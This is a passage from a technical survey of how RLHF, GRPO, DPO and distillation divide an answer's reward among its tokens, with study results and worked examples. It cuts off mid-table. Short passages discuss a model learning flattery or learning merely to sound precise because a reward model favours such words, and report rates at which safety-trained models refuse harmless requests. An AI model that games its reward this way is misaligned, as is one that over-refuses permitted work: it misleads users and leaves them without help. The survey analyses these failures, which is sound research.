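Wang and colleagues then trained models on mathematics with a reward for correct final answers, and let only the top 20% of tokens in each batch contribute to the loss. The reward was still sequence-level, because all the selected tokens in an answer received the same credit. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. A 14-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points, and an 8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.8. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results than training on all of them. The researchers think restricting the loss to the top 20% helps by keeping the model exploring. They found the benefit less convincing on a Llama model, which scored poorly with or without the restriction.

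Three groups retested the rule, with mixed results. *Which Tokens Matter?* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested it on smaller and older Qwen models. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. *Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the gain on written mathematics but not on questions about images. The scores below are averages over each study's own tests, so they are comparable only within a row.

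| Study | Model size and task | All tokens | Top 20% by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 32 billion, mathematics | 66.59 | 70.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | 14 billion, mathematics | 61.40 | 64.39 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 billion, mathematics | 53.71 | 54.23 |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion, mathematics | 34.39 | 34.35 |
| Lv and colleagues | 7 billion, mathematics | 29.05 | 29.88 |
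| Lv and colleagues | 3 billion, mathematics | 18.53 | 17.86 |
| Lv and colleagues | 1.5 billion, mathematics | 12.15 | 11.64 |
| Jin and colleagues | 7 billion, images | 57.11 | 56.54 |

The mathematics rows fit the original claim that the benefit grows with model size, but the reruns by Lv and Li stop at 8 billion parameters, so they don't test the large gains. The average in Li and colleagues' results also hides a fall on AIME from 5.8% to 1.8%. When they trained on a random 20% of tokens, the average was 33.7, which is within noise of the entropy rule's result. A random sample of tokens gives a noisier estimate of the same average update, so a model can do without most of its tokens even if the chosen ones aren't special. Matching full training with a fifth of the tokens is therefore weak evidence, at this size, that entropy identifies the most useful tokens.

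The image experiments show that entropy can miss tokens that matter. Jin and colleagues added noise to each picture and recorded which next-token predictions changed most. Of the 20% of tokens whose predictions changed most, only about 59% were also in the top 20% by entropy. A model reading a number off a diagram can be very confident about the next word, even though the answer depends on getting that word right. When the researchers selected tokens by a combination of entropy and sensitivity to the picture, the average score rose to 58.82.

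Uncertain tokens may not even be turning points. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly items like "sqrt", "times" and line breaks. Words such as "But", "Wait" and "Perhaps" were among the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability. Wang and colleagues ranked frequent words by average entropy, which may explain part of the disagreement. Lv and colleagues used both entropy and probability to drop tokens that were either very predictable or extremely surprising for their position. Their rule beat training on all tokens by 2 to 3 points at each of the three sizes, apparently with a single run per setting.

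### A topic is not a motive

All these selection rules changed what models know or how well they reason. Rathi and Radford hypothesise that their results extend to alignment, for example to filtering out stories about AI systems that turn on people, but they did not test this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

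Dishonesty is hard to filter at the token level. A filter for its vocabulary would mask "lied", "fraud" and "deceived", which people use to report and condemn deceit, but keep "I posted the cheque on Monday", written by somebody who had posted nothing. Rathi and Radford's classifier is better than a word list because it uses the surrounding text, but that text may not reveal the lie either. Rathi and Radford also acknowledge that medical knowledge is only a proxy for medical capability, since a token can help a model acquire a skill without looking relevant to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists a related open question, whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved.

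The reference model would determine which values selection by excess loss favours. A reference model trained on considerate conversations would assign "idiot" a low probability, so the word would probably drop out of the loss. But if the conversations were merely polite, the method would favour polite phrases just as efficiently.

The entropy rule has a different weakness. It can miss a strong bad habit, because such a habit produces little uncertainty. Suppose a model begins its reply to a poor business plan with praise 90% of the time and with candid criticism 10% of the time. The entropy at that point is 0.33, well below the 0.672 that marked the top fifth in the mathematics data. Training with a similar cut-off would skip the word where the flattery starts, even if a judge had given the whole answer a low score for being flattering.

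## How can one score be divided among the tokens of an answer?

A mask determines which tokens a model learns from, but in reinforcement learning the remaining tokens still share the score given to the whole answer. Researchers have tried to divide this score among tokens using human annotators, the reward model itself and forecasts of the final score.

### The same credit for every token

Most recent attempts start from GRPO, which samples a group of answers to one prompt and compares their scores. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) gives the advantage of answer i, which every token in that answer receives, as

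Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose a model answers the Wi-Fi question four times, and a judge gives 6 points for a working fix and 2 for a polite closing line. The four scores have an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3.16.

| Answer | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| Working fix, courteous line | 8 | +1.26 |
| Working fix, insult | 6 | +0.63 |
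| Useless fix, courteous line | 2 | −0.63 |
| Useless fix, insult | 0 | −1.26 |

Training on the second answer makes the insult more likely, and training on the third makes the courteous line less likely. Over the whole group, these errors only partly offset the correct signals, so the insult ends at −0.63 and the courteous line at +0.63. If the model had sampled only the second and third answers, their advantages would be +1 and −1, and training would make the insult more likely. Larger groups make such misleading samples rarer but take more computation.

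### Marking errors by hand

People can mark where an answer goes wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked three kinds of error in answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; claims that the supplied passages did not support; and missing information. The annotators often disagreed about where an error began and ended, but agreed fairly well on whether a sentence or clause contained one. The researchers therefore judged relevance by clause and facts by sentence. They judged completeness over the whole answer, since missing information has no location in the text.

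"Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training" (Wu et al., 2023) uses a separate reward model for each kind of error. During reinforcement learning, the last token of each clause receives +0.3 if the clause is relevant and −0.3 if it isn't, and the last token of each sentence receives +0.5 if the sentence is accurate and −0.5 if it isn't. In one example, an answer wrongly states that water takes longer to boil at high altitude, then correctly explains that its boiling point is lower there. The first sentence receives −0.5 for accuracy and the second receives +0.5, whereas a single preference score for the whole answer penalises both.

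Annotators took about six minutes per question to mark errors, the same as to compare whole answers. The model trained on marked errors gave more complete answers than the one trained on preferences in 19.5% of human comparisons, and less complete ones in 9.5%. Annotators preferred the overall quality of the error-trained model's answers in 30.5% of cases and the other model's in 24.5%. This difference of 12 answers in 200 could be due to chance.

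The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of location, because the two models learned from different judgements. The reward models for specific errors were right 70% to 78% of the time, while the one for overall preference was right only 57% of the time. Specific errors were evidently easier to learn to judge, and that alone could explain a better result.

A second experiment in the paper makes a cleaner comparison because both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector, Perspective. The researchers trained GPT-2 large to write less toxic text. One version received a single score at the end, and the other received, after each sentence, the change in toxicity that sentence caused. These changes add up to the final score apart from a constant, so both versions had the same goal. The most toxic of four continuations per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130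 after training with one score, and 0.081 after training with sentence scores. The sentence version also learned faster and stayed more fluent. Perspective also measured the results, so the experiment shows that locating the reward helps a model do better on the measure it is trained on, whatever that measure's flaws.

### Reading the division from the reward model

Human marks are expensive, and a reward model might already contain the information. Reward models are usually transformers, networks that process text by mixing information from different positions, using weights called attention. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among tokens in proportion to the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, at the position where it produces the score. If an answer scores 0.8 and "router" has a tenth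 of the attention, "router" receives 0.08.

They compared this with giving a single reward at the end and with giving every token an equal share. The figures are average rewards during training, so they reflect how quickly the model learned as well as its final quality.

| Task | One reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
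| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, dividing the reward equally among tokens produced most of the gain, although equal shares carry no information about which tokens matter. Much of the benefit there seems to come from shortening the delay between a token and its reward. The same was true of long film reviews, where training often became unstable with one final reward but stayed stable with either way of spreading it. An automatic judge preferred the dialogue model trained with attention-based shares to the one trained with a single reward 69% of the time, but that comparison did not include equal shares.

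Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the answer's score. If the reward model gives the rude Wi-Fi answer a score of 0.8, the insult gets a positive reward, which may be large if the model gave it a high attention weight. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough proxy for importance. It instead uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each piece of text with its average contribution across combinations with the other pieces.

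When the reward model scores each prefix of an answer separately, a token's reward can be positive or negative. *Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* runs the reward model on the answer up to each token and gives the token the change in score. This is potential-based shaping, as in the earlier example, so it leaves the goal unchanged. In the paper's illustration, an answer to whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse scores 0.80. The opening "Yes" receives 0.40, and the rewards for the other tokens, some of them slightly negative, add up to the rest.

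A reward model learns from finished answers, so its score for half a sentence may reflect how odd the text looks when cut off there rather than how the answer will turn out. Results with prefix differences are mixed. In tests with Meta's first LLaMA model, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before reinforcement learning. Plain PPO won 33.5% of comparisons and lost 31.5%, while PPO with prefix differences won 59.5% and lost 20.5%. With Llama 3, prefix differences raised the average reward from 3.97 to 5.63 but barely improved the results of GPT-4's comparisons, where the margin of wins over losses was 13 points, against 12.5 for plain PPO. Dividing the score among tokens by attention did worse than plain PPO on both models.

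Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, then tried prefix differences on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and got the opposite result. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests where a judge compares the model's answers with reference answers, the model trained with prefix differences won 13.2% of comparisons, against 37.4% for ordinary GRPO. The studies used different models, reward models and baselines, so the failure may not be general. But it shows that a reward model can rank finished answers well enough for GRPO and still give misleading scores to unfinished ones.

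### Forecasting the final score

PPO's critic avoids this problem because it learns to predict the final score from unfinished text, and the change in its prediction at each token can serve as that token's credit. But developers have had trouble making critics reliable. In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that an ordinary critic has to infer too much, because predicting whether half a solution will succeed requires knowing both the right answer and what the model tends to do next.

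They therefore gave the critic other answers that the model had written to the same problem, each marked right or wrong. These show which results are correct and where the model tends to make mistakes. The critic must not see the rest of the answer it is judging, or that answer's reward. If it saw either, it would predict the known outcome at every token, so the forecast would never change and no token would receive credit. When the researchers trained such a critic, it fitted its training data perfectly, but its forecasts had no correlation with useful ones.

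The critic's forecasts were checked by stopping solutions at several points, having the model finish each one eight times, and comparing the share of successes with the critic's prediction. Extra answers cut the critic's error from 0.17 to 0.08 in the first third of a solution, from 0.29 to 0.12 in the middle, and from 0.05 to 0.02 near the end.

In one of their examples, a model wrote the wrong result for a geometry problem, then retracted it and gave the right one. GRPO would reward the whole response, including the mistake, because the final answer was correct. The critic's forecast rose when the model corrected itself, so the correction gets the credit.

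The researchers then trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 1,024 answers, using PPO. They set λ to either 0 (the critic's forecasts alone) or 0.99 (mostly the actual outcome). The figures are accuracy on AIME 2025, where the model scored 9.5% before training and 19.0% after training with GRPO.

| Critic | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.3% | 11.5% |
| Shown other answers | 16.6% | 29.3% |

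The better critic helped only when PPO relied on it fully, and relying fully on the ordinary critic made results worse. The comparison with GRPO is less fair than the one between critics, because the better critic used many scored answers to each problem to make its forecasts, and the count of 1,024 doesn't include them.

Manvi and colleagues tested their method only on mathematics, with one small model and a critic that they did not update during training. The method doesn't require a right-or-wrong reward, so a developer could show the critic answers scored for honesty. But those scores would come from a fallible judge, and a critic that predicts them accurately would locate whatever the judge rewards, even where the judge is wrong.

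### Does it matter which tokens get the credit?

New methods often use extra information or change the size of the updates, so better results do not prove that the credit went to the right tokens. Two studies from 2026 tested this by holding the answer's advantage fixed and changing only how they divided it among the tokens.

*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied prompts with several requirements, each checked by a program and rewarded separately. The baseline, a variant of GRPO called GDPO, computes an advantage for each reward, adds the advantages together and gives the total to every token. In the Wi-Fi example, the answer with a working fix and an insult has an advantage of +1 for the fix and −1 for courtesy. The total is zero, so the model learns nothing from this answer.

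To find the tokens relevant to a requirement, the researchers ran the model over its finished answer twice, once with the full prompt and once with that requirement removed. A token is relevant if its next-token probabilities change. Its weight is

w = 0.5 + 0.5 × (relevance of the token / average relevance in the answer)

Suppose the fix and the insult are equally long, and each reward is relevant only to its own half. Each reward then has a weight of 1.5 in its relevant half and 0.5 in the other. The fix receives 1.5 − 0.5 = +1 and the insult receives 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so training encourages the fix and discourages the insult, whereas without the weights the two rewards cancelled out.

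On IFBench, which tests kinds of instruction absent from the models' training, the share of prompts where a model satisfied every requirement rose by 2.4 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains are modest, since IFBench results varied by roughly 1.5 to 2.6 points between runs. Averaged over all the instruction-following tests, the gains were 1.2 points for the smaller model and 0.7 for the larger. On the test closest to ordinary human judgement, in which a language model applied criteria written by people, the share of fully satisfactory answers rose by at most half a point.

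The method works best when a requirement concerns a small part of the answer. When a prompt asked for a particular closing phrase, that phrase made up about 4% of the tokens and held about 40% of the relevance. For a requirement about bullet points in the 7-billion-parameter model, the bulleted lines held 89% of the relevance but also made up 86% of the tokens, so the weights were nearly equal. Kindness or candour may often be spread across most of an answer, as the bullet points were. When the researchers taught models to call software tools, the new method produced the required format in 97% of test cases after ten training steps, against 2% for GDPO. The two methods were close by the end of training, so the gain in this experiment was mostly in speed.

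Working with preferences, Hu and colleagues used the gradient of the reward model, which shows how its score would change if a word in the answer shifted slightly towards another word. They combined this gradient with the probabilities of the words the language model might have written to estimate whether making the chosen word more likely would raise the score. Words that would raise the score get more credit in a good answer, and words that would lower it get more blame in a bad one.

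Both studies also shuffled the finished weights among the tokens of each answer. This keeps the weights just as uneven but assigns them to the wrong tokens.

| Test | Equal credit | Credit to chosen tokens | Same weights, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, 7-billion-parameter model (accuracy) | 71.6% | 73.2% | 71.0% |
| Everyday requests, 14-billion-parameter model (wins on AlpacaEval) | 37.4% | 49.6% | 32.6% |

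Shuffling the credit removed the gain in both cases, which is good evidence that location matters. Shuffled credit did slightly worse than equal credit for queries and clearly worse for everyday requests. The large gain on everyday requests came from a model with only light fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. When training started from Alibaba's finished chat model, the method raised the win rate from 72.8% to 73.7%, well within the variation between runs. A finished Llama chat model improved more, from 21.6% to 27.1%.

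These weights change the size of an answer's advantage at each token but not its sign. They range from a quarter to four, so if the rude answer has an advantage of +0.63, the insult still gets at least +0.16. Splitting the reward into separate qualities, as Zhai and colleagues did, can make the insult's credit negative, but somebody has to define the qualities and check each one.

The paper's examples also don't show what the model learned. One answer corrected "the Greek Empire" to "more accurately, Ancient Greece", and "accurately" received a very high weight. Hu and colleagues present this as credit for more precise terminology. But the weight would also be high if the reward model simply gave higher scores to answers containing the word "accurately", and training would then teach the model to sound precise.

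### Sentences and segments

Preference scores are noisy, which is one reason to divide them among units larger than tokens. *S2T-RLHF*, by Chen and colleagues, divides the score among sentences first. It estimates each sentence's influence by replacing the sentence with alternatives and recording how the reward model's score changes. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. In stress tests with larger updates, dividing the score only among tokens was more likely to make early training unstable, while dividing it only among sentences kept training comparatively stable.

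Their results favour sentences less clearly later in training. The token-only version ended with a higher average reward than the sentence-only version. The full method beat both in pairwise comparisons, but with GPT-4o-mini as judge its margin was 19 points over the sentence version and only about 7 over the token version. With a reward model as judge, the sentence version did better than the token version, though the gap between them was smaller. These preference tests used helpful and harmless dialogue, so they are more relevant to values than the mathematics results. They suggest that sentences make training safer at the start and that tokens add useful detail later.

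Yang and colleagues learned token scores from preferences between whole texts and ran into a related problem when combining the scores. If every token has a positive score and the scores are added, long texts tend to win. For example, twenty mediocre tokens at 0.5 each beat ten good ones at 0.9 each. The researchers also tried the average, a soft maximum, in which the best tokens count most, and a soft minimum, in which the worst ones do. The choice involves a judgement about values, because good advice can compensate for an insult under an average, but under a soft minimum the insult pulls down the score of the whole answer.

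In a January 2025 update, they report that token-level training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model beat training with one score per answer, by 45.8 to 40.8 on AlpacaEval and by 49.3 to 36.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. They nevertheless describe token rewards as too fine and point to follow-up work by Yin and colleagues, which gives one reward to each semantically complete segment. A segment such as "only an idiot" has enough context for a judge to recognise the insult and is short enough to keep the insult separate from the advice. The benchmark scores compare tokens with whole answers, so they support finer credit in general but do not show whether segments work better than tokens.

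### Matching the correction to the reward

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), introduced in 2025, moves away from treating tokens separately. When training uses answers written by an older version of the model, GRPO corrects for the difference with a separate probability ratio for each token, whereas GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer. *SignalReasoner* (2026) summarises the reason as the principle that "the unit of optimization should match the unit of reward". If the reward belongs to the whole answer, separate corrections for its tokens add noise, which builds up over long answers and can make training collapse beyond recovery.

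GSPO uses one ratio for the answer, which *Workflow-R1* (2026) gives as the geometric mean of the token ratios:

s = (π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x))^(1/T)

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose four tokens have ratios of 1.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Their product is 1.485, and its fourth root is 1.10. If the answer has a positive advantage and the limit is 1.2, GRPO clips the first token and trains on the other three. GSPO compares 1.10 with the limit and trains on all four. With a limit of 1.05 it would drop the whole answer. Taking the root lets developers use the same limit for short and long answers, as *Thinkquel* (2025) points out, but it also means that s is not the exact correction, which would be 1.485.

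*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) calls the whole-answer ratio theoretically well founded because it measures how much the current model differs from the one that generated the answer. Developers have adopted GSPO especially for long tasks. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of AI agents trained in several stages, used GSPO throughout because token ratios can make updates unstable over long sequences of actions.

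The principle of matching the units is compatible with token rewards. If a judge scores each sentence or token separately, each would be corrected separately too. When every update uses fresh answers, all the ratios equal 1, so no correction is needed. GSPO makes training on a whole-answer score steadier, but it assigns credit the same way GRPO does, so the insult in the second Wi-Fi answer still gets +0.63.

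## Can the difference between two models score each token?

Dividing an answer's score takes a judge of some kind, such as a person, a reward model or a critic. Two language models can score tokens without one. If one model behaves better than the other, a token that the better model rates as more probable is likely to be a good choice. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities:

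score(yₜ) = log [π₊(yₜ | text so far) / π₋(yₜ | text so far)]

Suppose a developer trains a model to be courteous, keeps a copy from before the training, and runs both versions on the rude sentence from the Wi-Fi answer. The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Courteous model | Earlier copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.69 |
| an | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| idiot | 0.002 | 0.02 | −2.30 |
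| would | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| need | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| to | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| ask | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.11 |

The scores add up to about −3, so the courteous model is about twenty times less likely to write the sentence. Most of the penalty falls on "idiot", although nobody marked that word. But the score reflects every difference between the two models. If the examples of courtesy happened to use British spelling, "colour" would score well too.

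### What comparisons of answers imply about tokens

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual goal of RLHF, with β as the strength of the KL penalty. The policy that achieves this goal is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

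r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

DPO also assumes the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. If people preferred y₁, the loss is

L = −log σ(β log [π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

Suppose people prefer the Wi-Fi advice alone to the advice followed by the insult. The advice has a log-ratio of +1 and the insult −3. Adding these gives the rude answer a log-ratio of −2, compared with +1 for the polite answer. With β at 0.1, the implied chance that people prefer the polite answer is 57%, and training widens the gap between the two log-ratios.

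The update itself contains no judgement about tokens. It pushes up every token of the preferred answer and pushes down every token of the other with equal credit. But each answer's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked out what the separate terms mean. For an optimally trained model,

β log [π*(yₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(yₜ | sₜ)] = r(sₜ, yₜ) + V*(sₜ₊₁) − V*(sₜ)

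V* is the value of a prefix under the best policy, counting the KL penalty. A token's log-ratio is therefore its own reward plus the change it makes to V*, which is its advantage. Suppose β is 1 and the insult is penalized 3 points, all at the word "idiot". If "Only" lowers V* from 0 to −0.69 by making an insult more likely, "Only" scores −0.69 and "idiot" scores −3 + 0.69 = −2.31, much as in the table. A harmless word takes part of the penalty because of what tends to follow it.

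The proof assumes that both answers start from the same prompt and run to an end, after which there is no more reward. It also assumes that people choose by the Bradley-Terry rule, applied to the sum of the token rewards. DPO can then fit the preferences that any set of token rewards would produce, but it recovers those rewards only up to potential-based shaping. For example, one judge might deduct 3 points at "idiot", while another deducts 1 at "Only" and 2 at "idiot", and gives the 1 back if the sentence turns out polite. Both judges give every finished answer the same total, so comparisons between finished answers can't distinguish them.

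Rafailov and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. One post was about a $38,000 offer for an entry-level position. When the researchers changed its summary to say $250,000 and "management position", the token scores singled out both errors and hardly changed elsewhere. They call this early qualitative evidence, and it doesn't show how often the scores pick out the right words.

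A negative score doesn't always mark a bad token. For text that the reference model writes, the average log-ratio equals minus the KL divergence between the reference model and the policy, so it can't be positive. When a policy shifts the probabilities of two equally likely words to 0.8 and 0.2, as in the earlier example, the words score +0.47 and −0.92, an average of −0.22. This also explains why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on those answers first, so the average score of typical preferred text has to fall.

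Reusing the scores as rewards has given weak results. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) compared token rewards from a DPO model with those from a model trained to reward tokens. On AlpacaEval, DPO alone scored 25.1. PPO scored 25.6 with the DPO model's rewards and 27.2 with the specialised model's. REINFORCE, a simpler policy gradient method, scored 24.3 and 29.3 respectively. Most of these figures have a margin of about 1.4 points, so training on the DPO model's token rewards did not measurably improve on DPO alone.

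### Versions of DPO that treat tokens differently

*Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats the KL divergence as a budget and argues on that basis for treating tokens unequally. Drifting from the reference model on tokens that don't affect quality uses up part of the budget without gaining any reward. Researchers have proposed several ways to use the budget better, not all of which evaluate individual tokens.

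In *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) changed only DPO's constraint, so the judgement still covers whole answers. They had noticed that a model trained with DPO drifts from the reference model faster on rejected answers than on preferred ones. Their method, TDPO, computes the KL divergence over all possible next tokens at every position, sums it for each answer, and penalises the difference between the two sums. On a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy against the preferred answers rose from 59.4% with DPO to 67.3% with TDPO, and the model's answers became more varied.

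*TGDPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varies β from token to token. It can use the token rewards implied by an earlier DPO model to set how far the new model may move from the reference at each token. In ordinary DPO, Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. With a separate β for each token, there is a Z for every prefix, and these terms don't cancel because the prefixes differ once the answers diverge. Zhu and colleagues derive a loss without these terms, after simplifying the problem by treating the prefixes as if they didn't depend on the policy being trained.

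T-REG, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, gets its two sets of probabilities from one model with two prompts. One prompt asks for a better version of the answer, and the other for a worse one. The token's reward is

r̂ = σ(log [π(yₜ | better) / π(yₜ | worse)]) − 0.5

If "idiot" has a probability of 0.001 under the first prompt and 0.05 under the second, its reward is −0.48, close to the minimum of −0.5. T-REG keeps the DPO loss and adds a second term. In both the preferred and the rejected answer, this term raises the probability of tokens with positive rewards and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. The second term can therefore penalize an insult even when people preferred the answer that contained it.

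*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) weights each token by the exponential of the log-ratio between a good and a bad model. These weights are always positive, so they can't change whether training favors or penalizes a token. In a preferred answer, they are limited to between 0.6 and 4.5. The weighting reverses in a rejected answer, where the worst tokens get the largest weights. The researchers tried three ways to make the pair of models and used Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, to judge the results on harmful requests.

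| Training of Llama 2 7B | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% |
| TIS-DPO, one model told to be harmless or harmful | 75.9% |
| TIS-DPO, one model fine-tuned on preferred answers and one on rejected answers | 89.6% |
| TIS-DPO, one model trained with DPO and one with DPO on swapped pairs | 96.7% |

Helpfulness barely changed. These are the largest safety gains of any DPO variant here, but the best version needs two extra DPO runs on the same preferences, and ordinary DPO didn't get the same amount of training. A control with equal weights reached 74.9%, so the estimated weights do help. A control with random weights fell to 21%, but that exaggerates how much choosing the right tokens matters, because Liu and colleagues drew the random weights from between −0.5 and 1.5. Roughly a quarter of them would have been negative, which would have reversed the training on those tokens.

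*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) needs no second model. It trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for the answer, because these produce the largest updates and tend to carry the most information. For example, in "22", which the model writes as two tokens, the first digit may be uncertain while the second is easy to predict. The method beat training on all tokens equally on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. However, like selecting tokens by entropy, it can miss bad tokens that the model gives a high probability.

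### Better on one benchmark, worse on another

Most of these studies report how often a language model picks the new model's answers over those of a fixed competitor. TGDPO beat the best rival method by up to 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. T-REG beat DPO by up to 3.8 and 4.4 points on the same benchmarks, respectively. A more recent variant shows that such gains can come with losses elsewhere.

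Earlier researchers had found that DPO's implied token rewards give too much importance to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, observed that these rewards also keep changing during training. Only 56% of the tokens with the strongest rewards early in training were still among the strongest at the end. They therefore trained a small network to recompute the token weights at every step from the size of each token's log-ratio and the reference model's uncertainty at that position. The uncertainty matters because log-ratios are noisier where the reference model is unsure.

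The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 rates answers in short conversations on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, wins | Arena-Hard, wins | MT-Bench rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
| Token weights fixed early in training | 41.2% | 38.3% | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5% | 40.5% | 7.9 |
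| Se-DPO | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

Se-DPO won the most comparisons on the first two tests, but its MT-Bench rating was lower than the model's before any preference training. It also won fewer MT-Bench comparisons than DPO, 40.0% against 46.3%. Zhao and colleagues leave the weaker MT-Bench results to future work. Se-DPO's answers were longer than DPO's, and judges of this kind tend to favour longer answers, though Se-DPO kept a large lead after a correction for length.

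The preferences in this experiment didn't come directly from people either. A reward model ranked five of the model's own answers to each prompt, and the best and worst became the training pair. A language model then judged the results. Better token weights can bring a model's answers closer to what these automatic judges rate highly, but the benchmarks don't test whether the model tells people unwelcome truths or whether its behaviour survives further training.

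### A teacher that scores every token

DPO produces its log-ratios as a by-product of training, whereas on-policy distillation uses log-ratios as the training signal. The model being trained, the student, writes an answer, and a better model, the teacher, supplies its next-token probabilities at every position. The student learns to reduce KL(π_s ‖ π_t), the divergence of its probabilities, π_s, from the teacher's, π_t.

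This divergence is the negative of the average of log [π_t(v) / π_s(v)] over the tokens v that the student might write, so the log-ratio acts as a reward for each token. If the student gives "idiot" a probability of 0.02 after "Only an" and the teacher gives it 0.001, the word scores about −3. A 500-token answer gets 500 such scores but only one outcome reward. Because the student wrote the text, the scores also cover the mistakes it makes, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's answers trains the student only on what to write after the teacher's prefixes.

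A teacher can also supply a token to write instead, which a penalty can't. In the used-car example, penalising the model for stopping too soon couldn't provide the missing sentence about the brakes. A teacher that has read the inspection report might give "However" a probability of 0.6 at the point where the student stopped, and the student can learn to write that word.

How fast the student learns depends on the direction of the divergence. Suppose the student gives "However" a probability of 0.01 and otherwise stops, while the teacher gives it 0.60. Reverse KL, KL(π_s ‖ π_t), pushes the word's logit up by only 0.05 because it weights each word by the student's own probability. Forward KL, which swaps the two models, pushes it up by 0.59, the difference between the two probabilities. Forward KL is therefore faster at teaching behavior the student rarely produces, while reverse KL mainly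 corrects what the student already does.

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra guidance in its prompt, such as a worked solution. The student is trained to match the teacher without seeing the guidance, so any improvement must come from changes to its parameters. The method needs no stronger model, but it can teach only what the existing model can do when given the guidance.

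### Two uses in safety training

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to teach models to refuse harmful requests. The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that often follows such training. In the paper's version, OPSA, a frozen copy of the model reads each request with added guidance, which leads it to refuse harmful requests and encourages it to help with harmless ones. The student sees only the request and writes its own answer, and the training loss gives equal weight to forward and reverse KL.

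The guidance has to change the teacher's behaviour, or there is nothing to learn. Fu and colleagues wrote 30 versions of the guidance and measured how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. They then trained three models with three versions each, choosing versions with rates from 9% to 78%. In every model, versions with higher rates led to fewer harmful answers after training.

The main comparison was with ThinkSafe, which also has the model generate safe answers under guidance but trains on those fixed answers with the ordinary next-token loss. The first and third columns below give results before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA. Before training, all five models refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests. The R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model.

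| Model | Harmful answers, % | Harmless requests refused, % (ThinkSafe / OPSA) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
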